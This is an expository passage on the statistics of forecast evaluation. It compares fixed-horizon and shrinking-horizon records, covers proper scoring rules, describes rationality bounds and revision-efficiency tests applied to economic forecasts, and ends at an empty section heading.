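# Scoring long-range forecasts over fixed and shrinking horizons

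## What are fixed-horizon and shrinking-horizon forecast records?

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, is the comparison of forecasts with what happened. A careless forecaster can be right once by luck, so evaluators collect many forecasts into a record and score them together. A *fixed-horizon record* contains forecasts of different targets, all made equally far ahead, such as every ten-year forecast an agency has published. A *shrinking-horizon record* contains successive forecasts of one target, which the forecaster revises as the target date approaches.

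Surveys of inflation expectations have produced both kinds of record. In the 1990s the investment bank Merrill Lynch asked roughly 70 British fund managers what inflation would be on a date two years away. It repeated the question every month for the same date until that date was one month away. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) used seven such target dates, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each. The polling firm Gallup instead asked each month about inflation twelve months ahead, so the target date moved forward with each survey and the horizon stayed fixed.

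In any such record, the *forecast origin* is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast. The *target date* is the date the forecast refers to, when an evaluator can check it. The *horizon* is the time between these two dates. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) measures it in weeks. For example, a forecast of economic growth issued on 1 July 2022 has a horizon of 26 weeks if it concerns 2022 and 78 weeks if it concerns 2023. A *revision* is the change between two successive forecasts of the same target. The *error* is the outcome minus the forecast.

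### A table of origins and targets

Suppose a forecaster predicts at the end of each year how many gigawatts of wind power a country will have at the end of later years. The numbers here are invented, and bold marks the forecasts with a three-year horizon.

| Origin (end of year) | Target: end of 2021 | Target: end of 2022 | Target: end of 2023 | Target: end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | **30** | 33 | 36 | 39 |
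| 2019 | 31 | **35** | 39 | 43 |
| 2020 | 32 | 36 | **41** | 46 |
| 2021 | – | 38 | 43 | **49** |
| 2022 | – | – | 46 | 52 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 55 |
| Outcome | 34 | 40 | 47 | 56 |

Each column is a shrinking-horizon record. In the last column, the target stays at the end of 2024 while the horizon falls from six years to one, and the errors are 17, 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1. The bold diagonal is a fixed-horizon record, with errors of 4, 5, 6 and 7. The forecast of 49 is in both records, and its error is 7 in each. Whether an error is part of a fixed-horizon or shrinking-horizon record depends on which other errors it is grouped with.

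This forecaster's errors shrink down the column, but almost anyone's would, because a nearer date is usually easier to forecast. Along the diagonal, where the horizon is constant, the errors grow by a gigawatt a year but hardly change as a share of the outcome, at 12 or 13 per cent. The errors on the one-year diagonal are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which suggests a slight improvement. Whether the forecaster is getting better therefore depends on the horizon and on whether the errors are measured in gigawatts or as a share of the outcome.

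Unlike the diagonal, the column contains revisions. In the last column they are +4, +3, +3, +3 and +3. Bakhshi and colleagues note that the error at any origin equals the sum of all later revisions, if the final step to the outcome also counts as a revision. For example, the forecast of 49 rose by 3, by 3 again and then by 1 to reach the outcome of 56, so its error is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. This sum is not possible along a diagonal because, as *Forking-Sequences* (2025) points out, a forecaster who works at a single horizon predicts each target exactly once and never revises the forecast.

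A row, which matters less often, holds forecasts of several targets from one origin, as when a finance ministry publishes its growth forecasts for this year and next. In *On Forecast Stability*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) sort pairs of forecasts by whether they share an origin and whether they share a target. They call a pair "vertical" if it has different origins and the same target (a column above) and "horizontal" if it has the same origin and different targets (a row). Pairs on the diagonal share neither, and are the special case where origin and target move forward by the same amount.

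*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also uses origins as rows, but its columns are horizons (one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on). In that layout, each column is a fixed-horizon record, and the successive forecasts of one target lie on a diagonal from lower left to upper right. Because layouts differ, it helps to read the column headings first.

Real records are also much less regular than the invented one. The German growth forecasts that Krüger and Plett study come from institutions that choose their own publication dates, and the 1,307 forecasts fall on 525 distinct horizons, about two and a half per horizon. An exact diagonal therefore has very few forecasts to average, so an evaluator has to pool neighbouring horizons.

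### Names that have changed places

Economists usually call a shrinking-horizon record "fixed-event". Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, explains that fixed-event forecasts keep the same outcome while the horizon changes, whereas in fixed-horizon forecasts the dates of the forecast and the outcome move forward together. He notes that a change in a fixed-event forecast must reflect a change in the forecaster's expectation, because the outcome being forecast is the same. He considers fixed-horizon forecasts better when a researcher needs a consistent measure of expectations for a model.

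The older literature can confuse readers because it uses "fixed horizon" and "rolling horizon" in the reverse of their current senses. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, use "Fixed Horizon" for a technique that studies successive forecasts of the same event. Nordhaus (1985), in the working paper *Forecasting Efficiency*, likewise applies "fixed-horizon forecasts" to revisions and "rolling-horizon forecasts" to a series about different events. This usage makes sense if "horizon" means the date of the event rather than the time left until it. The abstract of the journal article, published under the same title (Nordhaus 1987), refers simply to forecast revisions, so a reader who goes from the article back to the working paper meets the old terms without warning.

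| Source | Successive forecasts of one target | Forecasts of different targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, working paper of 1985 | fixed-horizon | rolling-horizon |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | fixed-event | rolling-event |
| Yetman | fixed-event | fixed-horizon |

Nordhaus and Durlauf examined roughly 1,200 adjustments to forecasts from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly. A reader who takes "fixed horizon" in the modern sense could easily mistake this for a result about forecasts at a constant distance, which Nordhaus and Durlauf did not test.

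Neither kind of forecast is an exact substitute for the other. Many surveys collect forecasts only for calendar years. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, collects most of its probability forecasts for the current year and the next. *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts* notes that the horizon therefore changes with each quarterly round. Researchers who want a twelve-month forecast often average the two calendar-year forecasts, with weights that depend on the month. Yetman was able to test this approximation because the same survey also collects quarterly inflation forecasts. In data from 1990 to 2017, the approximation differed from the real twelve-month forecast by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on average, about a tenth of the inflation rate.

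### Quantities, events and dates

The wind-power forecasts predict a quantity on a given date. A forecaster may instead give the probability that an event will happen by a given date, such as a 70 per cent chance that a river will flood before Sunday. Here too the question fixes the target date and the horizon follows from it, but the answer may be known early, as it would be if the river flooded on Thursday.

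A forecast of when an event will happen is a different sort of claim. In the flood example of Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, the forecast is the number of hours until the river first rises above a set level. The horizon is then itself the forecast. In terms of the table, the columns are target dates, and the forecaster's answer is the name of a column. Nobody can collect "all the ten-year forecasts" of this kind in the way one collects ten-year forecasts of wind power, because "ten years" is what the forecaster said and may be badly wrong. A person who in 2020 expects an event in 2030, and in 2025 expects it in 2035, has put it ten years away both times. (The "fixed horizon" in the title of Taggart and colleagues is yet another thing: the limit of seven days beyond which the flood model does not run.)

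The last two sorts of claim are connected, because a forecaster who gives a full distribution over dates also gives a probability for every deadline, perhaps 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. Each probability is an ordinary forecast of an event by a date and fits into a column. Scoring the whole distribution requires separate methods, especially while the event has still not happened.

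### Four scores

Squared error suits single-number forecasts, and lower scores are better. The 2019 forecast of 35 gigawatts for 2022 missed the outcome of 40 by 5, so it scores 25. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by stating the mean of their probability distribution for the outcome.

The usual score for the probability of an event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason for "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His original version adds up the squared differences for every category, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to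 2 and is double the modern score for a yes-or-no question. His ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19. Forecasting 30 per cent every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale those scores are 0.095 and 0.21, so comparing an old Brier score with a new one requires checking which scale each uses.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the target is a quantity. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20, the logarithm of 0.3, if it doesn't. Higher is better in this form, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) also uses. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) puts a minus sign in front, so that lower is better, and reports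 that most recent work does the same. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, but a log score of −4.6, and the log score's penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 1.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles a whole distribution over a quantity or a date. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecaster gives to a value of x or less, and y for the outcome. Then

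CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For any one x the integrand is just the Brier score of the forecast "x or less", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Take a forecaster who in some year gives even odds to 50 and 60 gigawatts for the end of 2024, when the outcome is 56. Between 50 and 60 the value of F is one half, so the squared gap is 0.25 all the way along, and 0.25 × 10 gives a CRPS of 2.5 gigawatts. Lower is better. A flat prediction of 50 would score 6, since for a single number the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

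The Brier score, the log score and the CRPS are all *proper*. This means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report what he or she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Using the absolute difference as the penalty would instead give people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.42 if they say 0.7, but only 0.30 if they say 1.

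Improper scoring rules can also rank the wrong forecaster first. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products and had several imaginary forecasters predict when each would fail. Two forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly while the other expected failures too soon and with too much confidence. The correct forecaster had the better CRPS (0.495 against 0.576) and the better log score. But the overconfident one ranked first among all the forecasters under a "linear" score, which rewards the density given to the outcome without taking its logarithm.

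### Which forecasts compare

Proper scores discourage dishonest reports but do not adjust for the difficulty of the question. By the formula above, a forecaster who knows the true probability q still has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 5 per cent chance. A better average may therefore mean only that the forecaster had easier questions. Accordingly, Waghmare and Ziegel describe comparing two forecasters as comparing their average scores on the same cases. They warn that even then, two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

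Much of the difficulty of a long-range forecast comes from how far ahead it looks. Krüger and Plett estimate that, for forecasts of German growth made in mid-September, a plausible 80 per cent range is about 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and about 2 points either side for the next. An average error that mixes the two kinds of forecast mostly reflects how many of each it includes.

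The wind-power table shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a second forecaster makes only one forecast, at the end of 2023, predicting 53 gigawatts for the end of 2024, and is off by 3. The first forecaster has made six forecasts of the same target, with an average error of 8.7. The second forecaster looks nearly three times as accurate on average, but at the only origin they share, the first missed by 1 and the second by 3. Comparing only shared origins and targets would fix this case, but over horizons of ten or twenty years two forecasters may share few such pairs, or none. Every method of scoring long-range forecasts therefore has to specify which forecasts can fairly be compared and what correction, if any, would make the others comparable.

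## Why do errors fall as the target date approaches?

A forecast made one year before the target date can draw on nine more years of news than one made ten years before it. We can estimate how much this reduces the error using a random walk, the simplest model of a quantity that changes unpredictably.

In a random walk, each year's value is the previous year's value plus a shock. The shocks average zero, are independent of each other and all have the same variance, s². If the price of some commodity follows a random walk and stands at Y₀ today, its price in h years will be

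Y_h = Y₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_h,

where each ε is one year's shock. The forecaster knows Y₀ but nothing about the shocks, so the best forecast, the mean of the forecaster's distribution, is today's price. It misses by the sum of the h shocks. Squaring this sum gives h squared shocks, each worth s² on average, plus cross products such as 2ε₁ε₂, which average zero because the shocks are independent. The mean squared error is therefore h times s².

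If a typical yearly shock is 5 dollars, the mean squared error is 25 at one year and 250 at ten. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows from 5 dollars to about 16. A steady trend adds no error if the forecaster knows it and includes it in the forecast. A forecaster who misjudges the trend by a dollar a year will be off by 10 dollars after ten years, on top of the shocks.

### Three records of one forecaster

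Suppose the forecaster always gives the best possible forecast of this price. An evaluator who collects only ten-year forecasts finds a mean squared error of 10s². One who follows each target through yearly revisions, from ten years ahead to one, finds (10 + 9 + … + 1)s²/10 = 5.5s². One who keeps only the last forecast before each target date finds s². Judged by mean squared error, the forecaster looks ten times as good in the last record as in the first, though equally skilled in all three.

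Raw average errors depend on the mix of horizons as well as on skill. A forecaster whose mean squared error is twice as large at every horizon, but who never forecasts more than three years ahead, would average (6 + 4 + 2)s²/3 = 4s², which is lower than the better forecaster's 5.5s².

How much the mix matters depends on the series. Many quantities, such as inflation under a steady monetary policy, tend to return to a mean. If Y is the distance from that mean, a simple model is Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t, with φ between 0 and 1. Each shock now fades, and after i years only φ^i of it is left. The mean squared error of the best forecast is

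s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^{2(h−1)}) = s²(1 − φ^{2h})/(1 − φ²).

Setting φ = 1 in the sum on the left gives the random walk's mean squared error, h times s². With a smaller φ, the error levels off at s²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series. At that distance the forecaster can only forecast the long-run mean, and looking further ahead adds almost nothing to the error. The table gives the mean squared errors of the three records, in multiples of s².

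| Record | Random walk | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten periods ahead | 10 | 4.62 | 1.33 |
| Revised from ten periods to one | 5.5 | 3.29 | 1.29 |
| Last forecast only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) uses the value of 0.5 to imitate quarterly US inflation. For such a series, nearly all the gain in accuracy comes in the last two or three periods. Any correction for horizon has to suit the series, because dividing each squared error by its horizon would make the long-range forecasts here look far better than they are.

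### The error as a sum of revisions

Just as the later revisions and the final step to the outcome add up to a forecast's error, their squares add up to its squared error, on average, if the forecaster is optimal. Write e₁₀ for the error ten years ahead, e₁ for the error one year ahead, and r₉ to r₁ for the nine yearly revisions in between. Then

E[e₁₀²] = E[r₉²] + E[r₈²] + … + E[r₁²] + E[e₁²].

An optimal forecaster cannot predict the direction of a revision, because someone who expects to raise a forecast by 2 next year should raise it by 2 now. Each revision therefore has an expected value of zero given everything the forecaster knew before it, including the earlier revisions, so the cross products average zero, as they did for the shocks. Patton and Timmermann use this argument to show that squared revisions add up, and treating the outcome as the final forecast gives the equation above.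 In the random walk, each revision is that year's shock, so the nine revisions and the last error contribute s² each, and the total is 10s².

The equation also explains why errors fall. Each revision reduces the expected squared error by the expected square of that revision. If no news arrives in a year, the forecaster doesn't revise the forecast and the expected error stays the same. This holds only on average. If a shock of +5 is followed by one of −5, the forecast made two years ahead is exactly right, and the forecast made one year ahead is off by 5.

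The invented wind-power forecaster behaves differently from an optimal one. The earliest forecast for the end of 2024 has a squared error of 17² = 289, but the squares of the later revisions and the final step add up to only 16 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 53. The other 236 comes from the cross products, which are all positive because every revision went up. One target is weak evidence, but a gap like this across many targets would mean that the forecaster could have predicted the revisions, which is what tests of revisions are designed to detect.

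### Bounds for an optimal forecaster

Patton and Timmermann derive inequalities that optimal forecasts must satisfy at different horizons. Here, a forecast is "optimal", or "rational", if it is the mean of the outcome given all the information the forecaster had. For an outcome Y, F_L is an early forecast with a long horizon, and F_S is a later forecast with a short horizon. The revision between them is d = F_S − F_L.

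If the forecaster is optimal, the later forecast, F_S, can't have a larger mean squared error than the earlier one, F_L. The forecaster could always have repeated F_L, and so changes it only if the change is an improvement on average. The two errors can be equal because there may be no news between the forecasts.

As the horizon grows, the mean squared error of an optimal forecast rises and the variance of the forecast falls. The forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so the two add up to the variance of the outcome, which is the same at every horizon. Long-range forecasts of inflation should therefore stay close to the historical average, while forecasts for the coming quarter should vary more.

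The last bound limits how much a forecaster may revise:

Var(d) ≤ 2 Cov(Y, d).

Replacing the forecast F_L with the revised forecast F_L + d lowers the expected squared error by 2E[(Y − F_L)d] − E[d²], which can't be negative because of the bound on errors. For an optimal forecaster, d averages zero and is uncorrelated with F_L, so the first term is twice the covariance of the outcome and the revision. That covariance must therefore be at least half the variance of the revision, so larger revisions must covary more strongly with the outcome. An optimal forecaster's covariance equals the full variance of the revision, which is twice this minimum.

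A forecaster with a bad model can violate even the bound on errors. In one of Patton and Timmermann's examples, each value depends weakly on the one before it (a coefficient of 0.1) and strongly on the one before that (0.8). A forecaster fits a separate model for each horizon, and each model uses only the latest known value. The mean squared error is then 28 per cent of the variance of the series two periods ahead but 75 per cent one period ahead. The forecast gets less accurate as the date approaches, so the forecaster would have done better to keep the earlier one.

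### What falling errors fail to reveal

Most poor forecasters still become more accurate as the date approaches, so the bound on errors detects few of them. Patton and Timmermann ran 1,000 simulations of a 100-period series modelled on US inflation and added random noise to the optimal forecasts. The noise was either equally large at every horizon or zero at the shortest horizon and steadily larger at longer ones. They tested each bound, along with a regression of the outcome on the longest-range forecast and all the later revisions. If the forecasts are optimal, that regression has an intercept of zero and coefficients of one.

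The table shows how often, in per cent, each test rejected the forecasts when there were eight horizons and the outcome was measured without error. Each test was set to reject optimal forecasts at most 10 per cent of the time.

| Test | Optimal forecasts | Equal noise | Noise growing with horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise with horizon | 5.2 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| Variance of forecasts falls with horizon | 0.7 | 18.2 | 100 |
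| Bound on revisions | 0.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Regression on revisions | 9.4 | 99.0 | 11.6 |

Equal noise adds the same amount to the squared error at every horizon, so errors still rise with distance from the target date, as they should. Noise that grows with the horizon makes them rise faster, and the test on errors almost never rejects the forecasts. The bound on revisions does much better because noise makes revisions larger without making them track the outcome. With four horizons, however, it detected the growing noise in only 16 per cent of simulations.

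These simulated forecasters knew the true process, whereas real ones have to estimate it. In a published comment on the paper, *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011) measured how this estimation affects a version of the regression test. They estimated a model of the correct form on 1,000 observations and tested its forecasts of the next 500. The test should have rejected 5 per cent of the time, but it rejected 11.6 per cent of the time. Their remedy is to simulate many new series from the estimated model, re-estimate the model on each, and see how large the test statistic usually becomes when the model is right. This correction reduced the rejection rate to 4.6 per cent. Long-range forecasters rarely have anything like 1,000 observations, so anyone using an uncorrected test could easily mistake a shortage of data for poor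 judgement.

### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare the Greenbook forecasts for its policymakers. Patton and Timmermann tested the Greenbook forecasts of GDP growth and two measures of inflation, the GDP deflator and the consumer price index, from the early 1980s to 2000. The forecasts covered the current quarter through five quarters ahead, and 79 quarters had a full set. Small p-values in the table are evidence against optimal forecasting.

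| Test | GDP growth | GDP deflator | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise with horizon | 0.591 | 0.966 | 0.639 |
| Variance of forecasts falls with horizon | 0.916 | 0.026 | 0.719 |
| Bound on revisions | 0.560 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Regression on revisions | 0.709 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| The same regression, with the latest forecast in place of the outcome | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

All three sets of forecasts pass the test on errors, but Patton and Timmermann reject optimality for all three at the 5 per cent level when they combine all their tests. Forecasts of the GDP deflator actually varied more at long horizons than at short ones. One reason for caution is that central banks often assume a particular path for interest rates when they forecast, so the Greenbook figures may not have been the staff's best guesses.

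In *Comment*, a response in the same issue as the final article, Croushore (2012) praises the tests but points out that forecasters can't learn from them what to fix. If forecasts are on average half a point too low, the forecaster can add half a point, but finding that revisions violate a bound doesn't indicate a similar correction.

He also asks whether the results depend on the years chosen, as they do in his own work on inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) followed this up in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* by testing the Greenbook inflation forecasts over a moving window of years. They found more evidence against rationality than full-sample tests had. The Federal Reserve underestimated inflation in the 1970s and overestimated it in the 1980s, and these errors cancelled out over the whole period. However,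 Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute the 1970s errors to oil price shocks that nobody could predict, so a run of errors in one direction doesn't by itself show that the staff ignored information.

### Lining forecasts up by event

Changing conditions can also distort the comparison between horizons. US growth became much steadier around 1984, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A forecaster in 1982 might well have made a larger error for 1983, one year ahead, than for 1985, three years ahead, simply because 1983 belonged to the volatile period.

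The solution is to compare forecasts of the same target. The argument for the bound on errors applies in volatile and calm years alike, because a forecaster can always repeat an earlier forecast of the same event. If the bound holds for each target, it also holds for the average over all targets, provided that every target has a forecast at every horizon. Patton and Timmermann prove the same for the bound on revisions, and for the forecasts themselves if their mean square is used instead of their variance.

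Forecasters can look irrational when their short-horizon and long-horizon forecasts cover different years. When Patton and Timmermann used all 89 quarters with at least one Greenbook forecast, the sample gained short-horizon forecasts from the volatile early years and long-horizon forecasts from the calmer later years. The consumer price forecasts then failed the test on errors, with a p-value of 0.000 instead of 0.639.

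The bound on errors can hold even when horizons are only approximate. For example, a Greenbook forecast labelled "one quarter ahead" could be one, two or three months from its target. The bound still holds for a group of such forecasts if each short-range forecast has a longer-range partner for the same target and nobody chooses the pairs after seeing the errors.

Lining up forecasts by event may not help when the definition of the target changes. Croushore cites January 1996, when US statisticians introduced a new method of calculating real GDP and reclassified some government purchases as investment. A forecaster who sensibly adjusts to a new definition may make revisions that violate the bounds.

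### Tests without outcomes

Official GDP figures can change for years after their first release, and it is often unclear which version a forecaster was trying to predict. Patton and Timmermann therefore also offer tests that do not require the outcome. If forecasts are optimal, the latest forecast is an unbiased substitute for the outcome when testing any earlier forecast. For example, the test of the bound on revisions can compare early revisions with the latest forecast. These are the only tests an evaluator can run today on forecasts for a target decades away.

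Such tests can expose a bad model. If a forecaster uses a one-lag model at every horizon for the series with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.8, the mean squared revision is smaller over two periods than over the last period alone, which can't happen with optimal forecasts.

Tests that use forecasts alone check only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. A forecaster could simulate a random walk on a computer and each year report its current value as the forecast of the oil price in 2050. The revisions would be unpredictable, and the forecasts would vary more as the date approached, as they should. The forecaster would pass every such test despite knowing nothing about oil. Once 2050 arrived, an evaluator with enough such forecasts could see that the revisions had no connection with the price.

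## What do a forecaster's revisions reveal?

A rational forecaster's revisions average zero because today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

If a forecaster is rational, today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts they might make tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019 draft of an article published in 2021) uses the example of two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25 per cent. After it, the probability is equally likely to be 50 per cent or zero, and the average of the two is 25 per cent.

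The rule applies to the average revision, not to the direction of any single one. If upward and downward shocks are equally likely, a rational forecaster can't predict which way the next revision will go. But a forecaster may rightly expect a small fall nine times out of ten if the tenth case is a rise nine times as large.

### Nordhaus's test

Nordhaus turned the rule into a test. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time, and weakly efficient if it contains all the information in past forecasts. Patton and Timmermann's bounds limit the size of revisions, whereas weak efficiency requires that earlier revisions not help predict later ones.

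This follows from the martingale property, because the forecaster already knows the earlier revisions when making the next one. To test it, an evaluator estimates the regression

r_t = a + b·r_{t−1} + u_t,

where u_t is the part of the revision that the previous one does not explain. For a rational forecaster, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, a rise tends to follow a rise, and the forecasts approach the outcome along a smooth path. If b is negative, each revision tends to undo part of the last one.

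A fixed-horizon record contains no revisions, so it can't be used for this test. Its errors are also harder to interpret. Two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so their errors are correlated even if the forecaster is rational. Successive revisions to the forecast of one target cover separate periods, so they don't have this overlap.

Nordhaus applied his test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, the correlation between revisions was positive, which suggests that the forecasters were slow to take in news. The tests were probably not independent, since the same news affects many forecasts, but chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided count. Earlier work by Nordhaus and Durlauf suggests a motive, because the adjustments were consistent with forecasters who dislike making large, rapid changes.

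The size of b measures how much the forecaster could have gained by revising sooner. If b is 0.33, a forecaster who has just raised a growth forecast by 1 point can expect to raise it by another 0.33 points next time, then by 0.11, and by about half a point more in total if many revisions remain. A rational forecaster would have raised it by 1.5 points at once.

### Pooling revisions across events

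A single target rarely provides enough revisions for a reliable test. In the survey of British fund managers that Bakhshi and colleagues used, 23 forecasts of an inflation figure give only 21 pairs of successive revisions. A single target may also be unusual, because one late shock can make every earlier forecast of it wrong in the same direction. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore do not count a run of errors on one target as evidence of irrationality, although the managers' average forecasts were consistently too high for six of the seven targets. Across all seven, they did find that the managers expected too much inflation, but they found no significant evidence of inefficiency in the revisions once they allowed for the correlations that rational forecasts would produce.

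Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling the revisions for several events in one regression, which makes the test more powerful when each event has few forecasts. He applied it to forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research and found negative correlations, where Nordhaus had found positive ones. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, presented his estimates alongside later ones.

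| Forecasts | Target | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Institute | GDP | −0.41 |
| UK National Institute | Inflation | −0.23 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Corn crop | 0.40 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Soybean crop | 0.21 |
| Consensus Economics, individual forecasters | GDP, seven countries | 0.09 |
| Consensus Economics, individual forecasters | Inflation, seven countries | −0.04 |
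| Consensus Economics, combined forecasts | GDP, twelve countries | 0.31 |
| Consensus Economics, combined forecasts | Inflation, twelve countries | 0.16 |

Consensus Economics surveys professional forecasters every month. Successive revisions by individual forecasters show little correlation, but successive revisions to their combined forecasts show a clear positive correlation, possibly because forecasters revise at different times. If half a panel responds fully to some news in January and the other half responds fully in February, the average moves twice, although each forecaster revised only once. An average that changes gradually is therefore weak evidence that any one forecaster is slow to respond to news.

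Franses and colleagues show that the sign of b has no single meaning, although economists usually read a positive b as smoothing and a negative b as overreaction. They treat a forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's intuition. If the forecaster ignores the model and makes a fresh, unrelated guess each time, an unusually high guess produces a rise and then, on average, a fall. In that case b is −0.5, even though the forecaster has not reacted to any news. A positive b most likely requires both too little weight on the latest news and too much on the news before it. Franses and colleagues also warn that many studies use biased standard errors, so the published rejections of efficiency are probably too frequent.

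### How far a probability should move

When the forecast is a probability, an evaluator can also test whether the forecaster changes it too much. Augenblick and Rabin add up the squared changes, including the last change to 1 or 0 when the outcome is known, and call the total *movement*. If a rational forecaster starts at a probability of p, the expected movement is p(1 − p).

As with other optimal forecasts, the squared changes add up on average to the squared error of the first forecast. Here that error is a Brier score with an expected value of p(1 − p). In the coin example, if the first toss is tails, the probability falls from 0.25 to 0 and stays there, so movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to 1 or 0, so movement is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average of the two is 0.1875 = 0.25 × 0.75.

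A similar rule covers questions that are still open. Between any two dates, expected movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which Augenblick and Rabin use as their measure of uncertainty. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces uncertainty by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Forecasters who regularly make large swings while their uncertainty falls this little are changing their minds too much. The evaluator can check the forecasts every month or every year, because the expected total movement is the same.

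Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event run 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and finally 1, when the event happens. The changes are 0.4, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.45. For a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average, so this forecaster's total is nearly six times as large.

That is suspicious, but one path proves little. The news may have swung, as it would if a leading candidate were indicted and the case then collapsed. Because movement is never negative, a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 can reach a movement of 5 in at most 5 per cent of cases, or those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. With longer arguments, Augenblick and Rabin lower this 5 per cent limit from a movement of 5 to 2.69 and then to 2.065. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31, but they have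 not proved it. A movement of 1.45 falls between the conjectured limit and the proved one. Even if the conjecture is right, an evaluator who searches hundreds of paths for the one with the most movement should expect to find some that move this much.

Averages over many paths are much more informative. Augenblick and Rabin used a forecasting study from 2011 to 2014 in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part but not for accuracy. Movement was 20 per cent higher than the reduction in uncertainty. Careless reporting could produce some excess movement, but it could explain all of it only if the random error in a reported probability of 50 per cent had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

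Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

Two other sources came much closer to balance. The baseball site Fangraphs uses an algorithm to update each team's chance of winning after every play, and over 11,753 games its estimates moved about 7 per cent too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, for 286,257 sporting events, moved 4.6 per cent too much, or 1.2 per cent once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Financial markets did worse. In *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (2023), Augenblick and Lazarus inferred probabilities from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. These probabilities moved so much that, under their assumptions, investors could have been updating rationally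 only if they were implausibly averse to risk.

The volunteers revised their forecasts too much, whereas Nordhaus's forecasters seemed to revise theirs too slowly. The strength of the news may partly explain the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in market data, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. Someone who follows a steady flow of minor news could therefore revise too much, while an economist facing a major shock revises too little.

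The test works for probabilities because they have a fixed scale. Forecasts of quantities such as wind power do not. Any sequence of single-number forecasts, such as 50 gigawatts, then 60, then 50 again, would be rational under some process, so the evaluator also needs the forecaster's stated uncertainty. If the initial distribution has a standard deviation of 5 gigawatts, the squared revisions should add up to 25 on average.

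### Why a rational forecast can drift

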